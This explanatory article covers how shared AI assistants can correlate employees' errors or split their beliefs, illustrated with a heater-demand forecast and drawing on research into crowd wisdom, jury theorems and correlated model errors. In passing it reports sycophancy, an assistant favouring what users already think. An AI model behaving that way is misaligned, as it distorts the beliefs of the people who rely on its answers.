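# Shared errors and separate beliefs when everyone in an organization uses an AI assistant

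## Two opposite predictions about AI assistants at work

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and drafts text in ordinary language, using a large language model, a system that generates text from patterns in a very large body of writing. Companies now buy assistants for their whole workforce, so people making a decision together may each have consulted the same product beforehand. Researchers warn of two opposite effects. One is that colleagues will come to make the same mistakes and have the same ideas. The other is that assistants that adapt to their users will leave colleagues with different understandings of the same facts.

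In August 2026, 32% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a week, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, Gallup's running record of workplace adoption. An organization in which everyone consults an assistant is therefore still unusual, though technology firms, where 44% of employees use AI daily, come closer. Kemp (2026) reported in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* that most people who use AI frequently see no change in how they collaborate. This is only slightly reassuring, because a manager cannot notice from one desk that eight colleagues have received the same wrong number.

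### Nine managers and one forecast

Suppose a maker of household appliances has to decide in spring how many of its new portable heaters to build for the winter. Nine managers (sales, marketing, finance, production, purchasing, customer service, product design and two regional heads) each write down a forecast, then meet to agree on one figure. All nine ask the same AI assistant about the market. In this example, demand will turn out to be 10,000 heaters.

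Suppose the model's information about the market comes from a year of unusually high heater sales, so every manager gets an answer that treats that year as normal. Each manager adjusts the answer a little and writes down a figure between 13,500 and 14,500, and the average is 14,000. Nobody at the meeting objects, because nine people seem to have reached nearly the same figure on their own, and the company builds 4,000 heaters too many.

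Alternatively, the assistant could fit its answers to each person. The sales manager, who has spent weeks chatting with it about a large retailer's order, reads about a growing market and writes 15,000. The finance manager, whose earlier chats were all about squeezed household budgets, reads about a declining market and writes 6,000. The other seven managers write numbers in between, each with a different explanation of who buys heaters and why. The nine numbers may well average close to 10,000. But the managers now have to reconcile nine fluent accounts, and each may take their own for the plain facts.

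Some companies forecast this way. *Estimating Demand Uncertainty Using Judgmental Forecasts* (Gaur, Kesavan and colleagues, 2005) studied a committee at Sport Obermeyer, a ski-wear manufacturer in Colorado, whose seven members ranged from the president to the customer service manager. Each forecast demand for 248 items. For a typical item, the forecasts had a standard deviation of 38% of their mean, and the mean missed actual demand by 61%. The more the seven disagreed about an item, the further off their average tended to be (a rank correlation of 0.385, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The relation held when the researchers allowed for the larger errors that come with larger sales volumes. A company can treat such disagreement as a warning and be more careful about how much it orders. In the first version of the heater case, that warning is gone but the error is just as large.

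### What goes into an assistant's answer

One product can produce both outcomes because the software assembles each answer from several layers. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook and Teams, is a convenient example because its maker documents it in some detail. As Microsoft describes the process, Copilot takes the user's question, adds relevant text from files and other content, sends the enlarged question to the language model and returns the response. Most workplace assistants have some version of these layers:

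- The base model is the language model itself. All nine managers share it, and so do the competitors who bought the same product. Microsoft does not use customers' questions or company data to train it, so ordinary use does not pull it towards one firm's view of the world.
- Company instructions are standing directions that an administrator sets for everyone, for example to answer briefly or to use the official price list. Everyone in the company shares these too.
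- Company documents include files, emails, meeting records and chats. This layer looks shared and is only partly so, since Copilot retrieves only what the individual user has permission to open. The finance manager's answer may rest on a margin report that the customer service manager cannot read.
- The user's own memory and chats are personal. In Copilot this layer holds saved memories, details that the software infers from past conversations, and the user's custom instructions, and Microsoft keeps all of it in a hidden folder of that user's mailbox. It is on unless someone turns it off.

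Copilot also lets users exclude work data when they want a general answer. Even then, it draws on the user's profile and personalization preferences, according to Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt*. So nine managers who all exclude work data still don't have identical assistants. They will also word their questions differently, whatever settings they use.

Which layer matters most depends on where the answer comes from. If the question is how many heaters the company sold last winter, and all nine may open the sales records, the answers should agree and be right. But no file contains the number of households that will want a heater next winter, so that answer has to come from the base model's general picture of the market or from the user's own chats.

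### Why separate judgments are worth having

The case for asking nine people goes back to a contest at a country fair, where visitors guessed the weight of an ox. Francis Galton analysed the guesses in 1907 and found that the crowd as a whole had come very close. People now call this the wisdom of crowds. It works because some visitors guess too high and others too low, so averaging the guesses largely cancels the errors.

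Errors cancel only if they are independent of one another and fall evenly on both sides of the right answer, as *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* explains. If two managers who have never met take their market figures from the same model, their errors are not independent, because any mistake in the figures affects both forecasts. The part of an error that all members share is their common error, and averaging does not remove it. More generally, the more closely two people's errors move together (their error correlation), the less the group gains from asking both.

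Human groups never came close to the ideal of independent errors. The error of an average of independent judgments shrinks with the square root of the number of judges. If the seven forecasters at Sport Obermeyer had made independent errors centred on true demand, a spread of 38% among them would have left their average off by about 14%. It was off by 61%. Most of that error was common to all seven, decades before AI assistants were available, and some of it came from things nobody could have foreseen, such as the weather. A fair test of assistants therefore has to compare an AI-assisted committee with a real unassisted one, which has its own shared blind spots, and measure how much common error the assistants add.

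The nine managers also discuss their numbers after writing them down. Cui and Yasseri (2024), in *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, distinguish the wisdom of crowds, in which someone combines independent judgments from people who have little or no contact, from the intelligence of groups whose members interact and adjust to each other. An average gives every number the same weight and leaves out the reasons behind it. In a discussion, the purchasing manager can mention that a rival has just cancelled its own heater, and the other eight can revise their numbers at once. But the first speaker may also sway the others, and then the nine judgments are no longer independent. Cui and Yasseri cite research in which a group's performance across many tasks was only weakly related to how clever its members were, and was higher when they took more equal turns in conversation.

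Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, had nearly 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia and then consult either their peers or ChatGPT. Those who talked to peers became more cautious and more accurate, while those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts got worse. The accuracy result is fragile because it rests on a single share. If the price had climbed far enough, the optimistic forecasts would have been more accurate. Consulting the same assistant also shifted the ChatGPT group as a whole in one direction, and this result carries over better to the heater company.

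### Monoculture and fragmentation

The first prediction would lead us to expect that shift. In a monoculture, many people rely on the same model, or on models that behave alike, for the same kind of judgment. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) argues that models mirror the dominant patterns in their training text, and that language and reasoning converge as everyone turns to the same few models for all sorts of purposes. The result is homogenization, a fall in the variety of ideas, texts or methods across people, whether or not the quality of each changes.

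A team of 28 scientists, with Jason Burton of Copenhagen Business School as lead author, applied similar reasoning to groups in a 2024 article in *Nature Human Behaviour*. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *How can we make the best possible use of large language models* lists the benefits the team saw, including translation and writing help that let more people take part in a discussion, and summaries that bring differing opinions together. But the team also worried that opinions that are rare in the training text may never appear in an answer. In Carnegie Mellon University's *New Paper Articulates How Large Language Models Are Changing Collective Intelligence Forever*, Burton warned that this can produce "a false sense of agreement". At the heater meeting, the purchasing manager privately doubts the 14,000 but keeps quiet after seeing that eight colleagues are close to that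 figure.

Sharing a model may still be worthwhile if it forecasts better than the people do. Nine identical forecasts that miss by 500 heaters are more useful than nine independent ones whose average misses by 1,000. Someone who predicts monoculture can accept that each manager's forecast improves and still argue that the company gains little from having nine managers instead of one. They can also argue that when the model fails, it fails for all nine at once, and nobody is in a position to notice.

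Fragmentation occurs when members of one organization hold different beliefs about the same matter because their assistants told them different things. The suspected cause is per-user adaptation, which is any process that makes an assistant answer differently depending on who asks. Memory is one such process. Sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to favour what the user already thinks or wants to hear, may add to the effect.

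In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) defends adaptation, arguing that developers now train models to please an average user who does not exist. If 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats, everyone gets direct answers. Gârbacea would rather have models fit their depth, formality and tone to each person. The paper concedes that filter bubbles (in which people mostly meet what suits their existing views) are a real danger, but considers them manageable if personalization has limits.

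But style is hard to separate from content. Gârbacea counts it as a legitimate difference that some users want answers to admit uncertainty while others want confident ones. Suppose two of the nine managers differ in this way. From the same evidence, one reads that demand could be anywhere from 8,000 to 13,000, and the other reads that it will be about 10,500. Neither answer is false, but the two managers now hold different beliefs about how risky a big order is, only because they prefer different styles of answer.

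Still, workplaces have defences against fragmentation that the wider public lacks. Colleagues see many of the same documents and sit in the same meetings, and sooner or later somebody asks why the numbers don't match. Fragmentation does most harm where people don't compare their conclusions, or compare them without asking where they came from.

Both predictions can come true in the same group. Suppose the base model's outdated picture puts the heater market at 14,000 for everyone, while each manager's memory and chats push the figure up or down, so the forecasts run from 11,000 to 17,000. The managers argue all afternoon about retailers, household budgets and the price of electricity. It feels like a healthy debate, but their average is still the outdated 14,000. The shared layers moved the centre of the forecasts, and the personal layers widened the spread around it. These are separate quantities,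 so reducing the shared error need not reduce the disagreement, and reducing the disagreement need not reduce the shared error.

This also makes the warning signal from Sport Obermeyer unreliable. Gaur and colleagues expected experts to disagree more about uncertain products because each expert uses different information or weighs different factors, so a wide spread in their forecasts reflects uncertainty in the market. If the spread comes from nine users' chat histories, it reflects differences among those users, and a company that still reads it as market uncertainty could worry about the wrong products.

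### Accurate estimates, varied ideas, coordinated action

How much this matters depends on what the organization wants from its members at the time. For an estimate, such as the heater forecast, disagreement helps when it comes from different information or different ways of reasoning, because the errors may then cancel. Random disagreement does not help in the same way, because a manager who picks a number at random widens the spread of estimates without adding useful information.

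A bad idea does less harm than a bad forecast. Suppose the nine have to propose ways of selling the heater. The company needs a few good proposals and can drop the rest, so an absurd suggestion wastes only a minute of the meeting, whereas an absurd forecast shifts the average. But nine copies of one sensible suggestion are worth about as much as one. Cui and Yasseri similarly distinguish tasks that call for divergent thinking, such as brainstorming, from analytical ones, such as solving a Sudoku puzzle. Homogenization should therefore hurt most in tasks that call for divergent thinking, even when each person's contribution gets better.

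Disagreement can do damage when people have to coordinate their actions. If production builds 10,000 heaters while purchasing orders parts for 6,000 and marketing buys advertising for 15,000, the company pays for the mismatch, even if the three figures average out close to the truth. A shared figure that was slightly wrong would have cost less. *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence*, a paper on simulated groups, describes the idea that good teams must trade variety of thought against efficiency as long-proposed but "hitherto unsubstantiated", so nobody should expect a formula for the right balance. The heater company's difficulty is partly timing. Its managers need to differ until the meeting has settled on a number and then work from that number the next morning, with the same assistant open on all nine screens throughout.

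## How shared errors change a group's accuracy

Each of the nine heater managers can become a better forecaster while their combined forecast gets worse. An example with three managers shows how this happens.

### Individual error, group error and disagreement

Suppose again that demand turns out to be 10,000 heaters. Three managers, working alone, forecast 8,000, 11,000 and 14,000. Their average is 11,000, so the group misses by 1,000, although one member misses by 4,000 and another by 2,000.

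According to the diversity prediction theorem, associated with the social scientist Scott Page, the squared error of the group's average equals the mean squared error of the individuals minus the variance of their judgments. The variance is the mean squared distance from the group's average, so it measures how much the members disagree. In thousands of heaters, the individual errors are −2, 1 and 4, and their squares are 4, 1 and 16, with a mean of 7. The distances from the average are −3, 0 and 3, which gives a variance of 6. Subtracting 6 from 7 gives 1, the square of the group's error.

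Each person's error is the group's error plus that person's distance above or below the group's average. Those distances sum to zero, so when we square the errors and take the mean, the result is always the group's squared error plus the mean squared distance from the average. *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020) notes that this doesn't require people's estimates to be independent.

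Now the three managers get an assistant that forecasts demand of 12,500. Its squared error is 6.25, slightly lower than the managers' mean of 7, so they have some reason to listen to it. Each manager moves two-thirds of the way towards its forecast, and their forecasts become 11,000, 12,000 and 13,000. The managers' mean squared error falls from 7 to 4.67. But the variance of their forecasts falls from 6 to 0.67, and their average forecast is now off by 2,000 heaters instead of 1,000, which raises its squared error from 1 to 4.

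*Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, a 2024 paper, gives the general rule in its appendix. The change in average individual error equals the change in group error plus the change in variance. Here variance fell by 5.33 and group error rose by 3, so average individual error fell by 2.33. A company that checks only whether each employee forecasts better with the assistant would record a success, even though the group's error rose.

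*Wisdom of crowds* (2020) stresses that the theorem guarantees only that a group's squared error never exceeds the mean squared error of its members. More disagreement therefore does not always mean less error. Had the three managers forecast 4,000, 11,000 and 18,000, the variance would have been more than five times as large, but the average would still have been 11,000. The group's error would not have changed, because the managers' mean squared error would have risen by as much as the variance. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) likewise argues that even a diverse group needs ability.

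The guarantee also depends on how the company counts its losses. *Collective Error = Average Individual Error*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, ties the benefit of averaging to a convex measure of error, in which each further unit of error adds at least as much to the loss as the last. Unsold heaters roughly fit this, but a bonus that pays only for a forecast within 500 of the truth does not. If three managers forecast 8,000, 10,000 and 15,000, picking one at random wins the bonus a third of the time, while their average of 11,000 never wins it.

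### What nine correlated judgments are worth

The theorem describes one forecast after the fact. To decide in advance how many people to ask, a company needs to know how large the error of their average will typically be over many questions. Suppose that n people each have errors with standard deviation s, centred on the truth, and that every pair of them has the same error correlation r. The variance of their average error is then

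s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

The variance of the sum of the n errors consists of n individual variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances between pairs, each equal to rs². Dividing by n² gives the formula. With r = 0, it reduces to s²/n, the ordinary benefit of averaging. With r = 1, it stays at s², so adding a second person does not reduce the variance.

As the group grows, the variance of its average estimate falls towards rs², where s is the typical error of one estimate and r is the correlation between errors. Suppose the managers each have a typical error of 2,000 heaters and their errors have a correlation of 0.25. The average of nine estimates would typically be off by about 1,155 heaters, compared with about 667 if the errors were independent. With an infinite number of managers, the average would still typically be off by 1,000.

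The same formula gives an effective number of judges, meaning the number of independent people whose average would be equally accurate:

n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

With r = 0.25, nine managers are worth three independent ones. Nine hundred would be worth just under four, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller set of independent ones, and called the upper bounds on precision "remarkably low". The formula also applies to AI models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine models with a mean correlation of 0.39 were worth 2.18 independent judges.

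A group with a high effective number can still be inaccurate, because everyone may err in the same direction on every question, for example if the assistant always overstates demand. Page writes a group's expected squared error as squared bias, plus a variance term that shrinks as the group grows, plus a covariance term that counts slightly more. A shared error that is sometimes too high and sometimes too low appears in the covariance, while one that always goes the same way appears in the bias and is missed by a correlation calculated around each person's average error. A company can correct a steady bias once it has enough past forecasts to notice it.

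### Majority votes and unanimous mistakes

Many decisions are yes-or-no questions, such as whether the heater company should open a second production line. The classic result for such questions is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. If an odd number of people vote independently, and each is right with the same probability above one half, the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty. For example, if each manager is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time in a group of three and 90% of the time in a group of nine.

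Votes are not independent when the voters share an assistant or other evidence, even if the ballot is secret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a version of the jury theorem that allows for such common causes. In this version, larger groups are still more accurate, but only up to a limit, which is the proportion of cases in which the shared evidence points towards the truth plus half the proportion in which it points neither way.

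A voting model that Boland, Proschan and Tong introduced in 1989 has nearly the right form for estimating how much it matters if everyone sometimes copies the assistant. In the model, each voter adopts the view of an "opinion leader" with some probability and otherwise votes on their own judgment. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, showed that when the leader is exactly as competent as the voters, the correlation between two votes is the square of the copying probability. This is because two votes are linked only when both people copy, so copying half the time gives r = 0.25.

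Suppose the assistant takes the leader's place and is also right 70% of the time. Each manager votes correctly with probability 0.85 when the assistant is right and 0.35 when it is wrong. Each manager is still right 70% of the time overall, but the majority of nine is now right only 75% of the time instead of 90%. Adding more people also stops helping in this example. A committee of five does slightly better than a committee of nine, and a very large one is right 70% of the time, the same as a single manager.

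A large group can outvote a wrong assistant if each voter has a more than one-half chance of both ignoring it and being right unaided. Karge credits Goodin and Spiekermann with identifying this threshold. Managers who are right 70% of the time unaided meet it if they copy the assistant less than about 29% of the time. If they copy it more than that, a large enough group is right as often as the assistant is.

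If a better assistant is right 90% of the time and the managers still copy it half the time, each manager's accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, but the accuracy of a majority vote among the nine rises only from 90% to 91%. With these numbers, the assistant has to be right about 89% of the time before it improves the vote. Below that level, each manager may become more accurate while the vote becomes less accurate.

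A unanimous vote is much weaker evidence that a group is right when its members share an AI assistant. Nine independent managers would all be wrong about once in 51,000 decisions. If they each copy the same equally competent assistant half the time, they are all wrong about once in 161. They also all agree on the right answer more often, but that rate rises by a much smaller factor. As a result, the share of unanimous votes that are wrong rises from about one in 2,050 to about one in 27.

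Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, simulated the same effect for a person who consults 14 AI advisers, each right 70% of the time. If the advisers are independent, all 14 are wrong about once in 20 million questions. The researchers then added a hidden common factor that partly decides whether each adviser is right. When this factor was moderately strong, all 14 were wrong about once in 2,000 questions, and when it was stronger, about once in 66.

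Sasahara and colleagues also looked at how often a panel splits, with at least two advisers on each side. Twenty independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time have a correct majority in more than 99.999% of cases, yet they split on about 61% of questions. A healthy group should therefore produce some dissent. Among the 14 advisers, the split rate fell from about 95% with independent errors to 63% under the stronger common factor. A company could check whether its own votes split less often than independent errors would predict, but it would first have to account for question difficulty, because easy questions also produce agreement.

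Ladha proved in 1992 that a majority can still be reliable when votes are correlated, as long as the average correlation is low enough. Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different*, restate the theorem as a lower bound on the probability that the majority is right, and the bound falls as positive correlation rises. For nine managers who are each right 70% of the time, it falls from 63% to 36% when r rises from 0 to 0.25. The true probabilities in the copying example were 90% and 75%, well above the bound. Negative correlation raises the bound, because when people err on different questions, those who are right can outvote those who are wrong.

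Positive correlation can even make a majority vote more accurate. Sasahara and colleagues give the example of three advisers who are all right half the time, split two to one in favour of the truth 30% of the time, and are all wrong 20% of the time. Each is right 70% of the time and their votes have a correlation of about 0.52, yet the majority is right 80% of the time, against 78% for independent advisers. Many of their errors are made by a lone dissenter, who is outvoted, and the rest occur when all three are wrong, though two errors would have been enough to lose the vote. An assistant that everyone copies to the same degree tends not to produce this pattern, but the example shows that r alone does not determine how accurate a majority vote will be.

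### Nine managers with one assistant

Forecasters usually blend advice with their own view instead of copying it. The following model uses invented numbers for illustration. Errors are in hundreds of heaters. Each manager's own error has a standard deviation of 10 and is independent of everyone else's. The assistant's error is smaller, at 6, and is the same for all nine managers. Each manager gives the advice a weight w of 0.5, so the final forecast lies halfway between the manager's own figure and the assistant's.

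The model also allows the assistant to lean towards what its user already thinks. It mirrors a share m of the user's own error, so m = 0 means everyone gets the same answer, and m = 1 means the user's whole error comes back inside the advice. A manager's final error is then (1 − w + wm) times their own error, plus w times the common error. Averaging over n managers shrinks the first part but not the second, and the variance of the group average is

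(1 − w + wm)² · 100/n + w² · 36.

| Arrangement | Typical error of one manager | Typical error of the average of nine |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 10.0 | 3.33 |
| Same advice for all, weight 0.5 | 5.8 | 3.43 |
| Advice that mirrors half the user's error | 8.1 | 3.91 |
| Advice that mirrors all of it | 10.4 | 4.48 |
| Same advice for all, weight 0.74 | 5.1 | 4.50 |
| Nine unaided forecasts, assistant counted once | 10.0 | 2.91 |

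When all managers get the same advice, each one's typical error falls from 10 to 5.8, but whether the group's average improves depends on the group's size. For three managers, the error of the average falls from 5.8 to 4.2. Shared advice improves the average for groups of up to eight and worsens it for larger groups, because averaging already removes most of a large group's private errors and the advice mainly adds an error that everyone shares. For nine managers, the error of the average rises from 3.33 to 3.43, which is too small a difference to justify banning an assistant. For a hundred managers, it triples from 1.0 to 3.0.

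Mirroring keeps the managers' forecasts apart but makes the group less accurate than giving everyone the same advice. When m = 1, the forecasts are as widely spread as if the managers had never used the assistant, and their errors have a correlation of only 0.08, compared with 0.26 when everyone gets the same advice. But the average of nine is off by 4.5, because the managers keep all their private errors and take on half of the assistant's. Someone who judged the group only by how much its members disagree, or by its low r, would therefore prefer mirroring.

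The managers' own interests don't solve this problem either. A manager minimizes their own error, at 5.1, by giving the assistant a weight of about 0.74. If all nine do this, their average is off by 4.5, the same as under full mirroring. Hong, Page and Riolo (2012), in *Incentives, Information, and Emergent Collective Accuracy*, found a similar conflict in a simulation. Their artificial agents predicted whether an outcome would be good or bad from a few of its attributes, and then voted. When agents could copy the models of more successful agents, the group's accuracy fell. The group was most accurate, and its individual members least accurate, when agents learned alone and earned more for being right when others were wrong. The agents copied one another rather than a shared assistant, but in both cases an individual who becomes more accurate by copying adds less to the group's accuracy.

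The last row of the table shows the best result of the six. The managers forecast without help, and someone combines their average with the assistant's figure, giving the assistant a weight of 24%. That is less than half the weight each manager gave it, because its figure is combined with the average of nine people's forecasts instead of one person's. This counts the assistant's information once, in proportion to its accuracy. The managers could get the same result if all nine consulted the assistant and each gave it a weight of 24%, but they would have to know how many colleagues were doing the same. *Combining Overlapping Information*, a paper in *Management Science*, examined the general problem of a decision maker whose experts draw on shared information. One practical way to count the assistant's information only once is to collect the managers' forecasts before anyone opens the assistant.

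These results depend heavily on the assumption that unaided managers make independent errors. The forecasters at Sport Obermeyer did not. Suppose the managers' errors have a correlation of 0.2 and the assistant's errors are unrelated to theirs. The unaided average of nine managers is now off by 5.4, and shared advice with a weight of 0.5 reduces this to 4.0. Once the correlation among the managers' errors exceeds 0.12, such advice helps a group of any size, because it dilutes an error they already share. But the assistant may have learned from the same trade press the managers read. If its error is perfectly correlated with the one they share, the average of nine is again off by 5.4, and the advice no longer helps. To predict the effect of the advice, a company therefore needs to know both how accurate the assistant is and whether it is wrong about the same things as its people.

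The effect of shared advice depends heavily on the assistant's accuracy. In the original model with independent managers, reducing the assistant's error from 6 to 4 makes shared advice useful for groups of up to 18. If the assistant's error is 10, the same as a manager's, shared advice makes even a group of four less accurate. The model also assumes that everyone gives the advice the same weight, that neither the people nor the assistant has a consistent bias, and that the group averages its answers without discussion.

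### When several people choose from one pool

So far the managers have produced one joint answer, but shared judgment causes a different problem when people choose separately from the same limited set. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) analyses this problem for two firms that each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms, but neither firm can see it.

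Each firm first chooses how to rank the candidates. It can use its own human evaluators, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or buy a more accurate algorithm that gives every customer the same ranking. The two firms then hire in random order. The first takes the top candidate on its list, and the second takes the highest remaining candidate on its own list. Kleinberg and Raghavan measure social welfare as the total true value of the two people hired.

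If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm has to take the second name on the list. An equally accurate independent ranking might put a different name at the top, and the second firm could then hire its own first choice. Under the first of the theorem's two conditions, when the top names differ, a first choice is better on average than a second choice. If the top names are the same, the second firm takes the second name either way and loses nothing. An independent ranking is therefore valuable even when it is no more accurate, and a firm will give it up only for a large enough gain in accuracy.

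The other condition is that a firm hiring second does better when its rival used a less accurate ranking. This is plausible, because that rival is more likely to have passed over the best candidate.

When the algorithm is only as accurate as the human evaluators, a firm whose rival uses it prefers its own evaluators. As the algorithm gradually improves, the firm reaches a point where it is indifferent. At that point, if both firms use the algorithm, each earns what a firm with human evaluators would earn against a rival with the algorithm. A firm with human evaluators would earn more against a rival that also had human evaluators, because that rival is weaker competition, so both firms would be better off if neither used the algorithm. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate still, each firm strictly prefers it whatever the other does, but the total value of their hires remains lower than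 if both used human evaluators. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road leaves every driver with a longer journey.

In a small example, again with invented numbers, three candidates are worth 10, 6 and 2. The rankings follow the Mallows model, a standard formula in which each pair in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely, by a factor of 2 for the human evaluators and 2.2 for the algorithm. If both firms use human evaluators, each can expect a hire worth 6.966. If one firm adopts the algorithm, its expected hire rises to 7.126 and its rival's drops to 6.908. If the rival then adopts it too, both end up at 6.955. Compared with when both firms used human evaluators, the expected value of the first hire has risen from 7.71 to 7.91, but that of the second has fallen from 6.22 to 6.00. The combined value of the two hires is highest when only one firm uses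 the algorithm, but the other firm can improve its own hire by adopting it.

The loss in this example is less than a fifth of one percent, and the losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are also modest. In one case with three candidates and normally distributed ranking errors, the algorithm lowered total value by about 4%. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm got 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. Kleinberg and Raghavan can construct much worse cases, but they also show that sharing an algorithm has no effect under another standard ranking formula, the Plackett–Luce model, so a firm should use the most accurate ranking available. A much more accurate algorithm raises total value under any of these formulas. The theorem proves that harm can occur without any unusual shock or breakdown, but it does not prove that harm is common.

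The result depends on both firms hiring from the same pool. If each had its own candidates, both could hire the algorithm's first choice, and in the small example each would do better, getting 7.91 instead of 7.71. The result doesn't apply to the heater forecast either, because one manager's use of a number does not stop another from using it. The model fits cases inside a company where one choice removes an option for everyone else, such as two departments recruiting from the same group of trainees, or research teams deciding which projects to take on. If all the teams ask one assistant which projects look promising, nobody may take on the ones it underrates.

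Later work disputes how serious the problem is. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight limit on how much value a hiring market can lose when firms share advice, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the markets it models. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) distinguishes sharing a tool from relying on a single judgment. In its hiring simulations, firms did best when they all used one ranking that combined several different algorithms. Separate algorithms for each firm came a close second, and a single algorithm for everyone came last, somewhat further behind. The combined ranking did best because every decision drew on all the available information, whereas a firm with its own algorithm used only a small part of it. Similarly, in the heater company's best arrangement, everybody can use the same figure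 without harming accuracy because it combines nine independent judgments.

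## Whether AI models make the same mistakes and people adopt them

The calculation for the nine managers assumed that the assistant makes the same error for everyone and that everyone moves part of the way towards it. A company might avoid the shared error by buying assistants from several developers, if their models make different mistakes. Its employees might avoid adopting the error by recognizing bad advice and ignoring it. Neither approach is dependable, although the evidence against them is weaker than it appears from the headline figures.

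### How often two models give the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models on two public leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on standard tests. Hugging Face's leaderboard supplied 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and Stanford's Helm supplied 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions. Two good models usually agree because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two models chose the same wrong option.

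A Helm question has three wrong options, so two models that both missed it and picked among those options at random would match a third of the time. The average pair matched 60% of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, which lowers the random rate to about 13%, but the average pair still matched 42% of the time. Some pairs matched almost every time. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed.

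In a third test, 20 models rated how well applicants' CVs fitted various job descriptions, a task much closer to office work. The researchers calculated each model's error by subtracting a human rating from the model's rating. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different developers correlated at about r = 0.65. This figure is probably too high, because any mistake by the human rater affects both models' calculated errors.

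Mistakes overlapped more between models from the same developer, but only by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on Helm. A shared base architecture added about 8 points on Hugging Face, and models of similar size also overlapped more. On Helm, accuracy mattered most. When two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer an estimated 74% of the time, even if they come from different developers. A company that buys the two best assistants from rival firms may therefore get less variety than it expects. The models studied date from 2024 or earlier, and their successors miss far fewer such questions. If the pattern has held, the newer models share a larger proportion of their remaining mistakes.

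This also limits what a company gains by having one assistant check another's work. Kim and colleagues used some models to grade the others' answers. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted any wrong answer that it would have given too. This inflation was often larger for models from the grader's own developer. Each grader also underrated more accurate models, because it rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong.

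The researchers then simulated hiring with real CVs. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of its ranking. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of that 20% must be unsuitable applicants whom competent firms would all reject, so the figure reflects shared good judgment as well as shared errors.

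### Hard questions and tempting wrong answers

Random guessing is a weak baseline because exam writers design some wrong options to be tempting, and two people who had never met would often choose the same one. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) builds a larger objection on this point. Nikhil Garg and Manish Raghavan take monoculture seriously. Garg also worked on the leaderboard study, and Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 paper on firms that share a hiring algorithm.

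Suppose two models each answer 70% of questions correctly. Half the questions are easy, and each model gets 95% of them right. The other half are hard, and each gets 45% right. On any given question, the models succeed or fail independently. Both fail on about 15% of all questions, compared with 9% if every question were equally hard. Their errors have a correlation of 0.30, even though neither model has influenced the other and they may have nothing in common except the test.

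Jo and colleagues therefore reanalysed both leaderboards with a baseline that accounts for difficulty. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from the same set of answers. They modelled every answer option separately, so the baseline also accounts for wrong options that tempt everyone. The correlations shrank sharply, and some turned slightly negative.

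But a baseline can also explain away real correlation, because when all the models in a sample are alike, a mistake they all make looks like the result of a hard question. The paper includes a proof that, with enough hidden factors, any pattern of answers can appear independent, however uniform it is. In a second experiment, the researchers analysed OpenAI's models alone, which probably share much of their design and training, and found that the correlation between them was indistinguishable from noise. The correlation reappeared as the researchers added other developers' models to the sample.

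Jo and colleagues could not tell whether the Helm models err independently or are so similar that the method cannot detect the similarity. The results were clearer for the Hugging Face models, which fell into two clusters that matched who had built them rather than which subjects they were good at. Question difficulty doesn't explain this pattern. The researchers conclude that there is some real monoculture among these models. They recommend that anyone measuring monoculture justify their choice of models and questions, try several baselines, and explain any disagreement between the results.

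Which baseline a company should use depends on what it is deciding. If it is deciding whether to buy an assistant from a second developer, it should exclude overlap caused by hard questions, because a different model would make the same mistakes. If it wants to know how far to trust nine managers who agree, the cause of the overlap hardly matters, because a question that misleads every model still produces a common error. If it wants to know whether assistants have made its decisions worse, it should measure how hard the questions are for its own staff, because a question that every model gets wrong may be easy for a purchasing manager who spoke to a supplier that morning.

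### The same model with different inputs

Models can also agree because their users gave them the same text. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) separated this cause from the effect of the model itself in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*. Four copies of one model each had to decide, without communicating, whether to take part in an activity. The target was for one third of them to take part, and the group's loss was the squared difference between the actual share and one third. If each copy took part at random with a probability of one third, the average loss would be 0.056, and all four would make the same choice about a fifth of the time.

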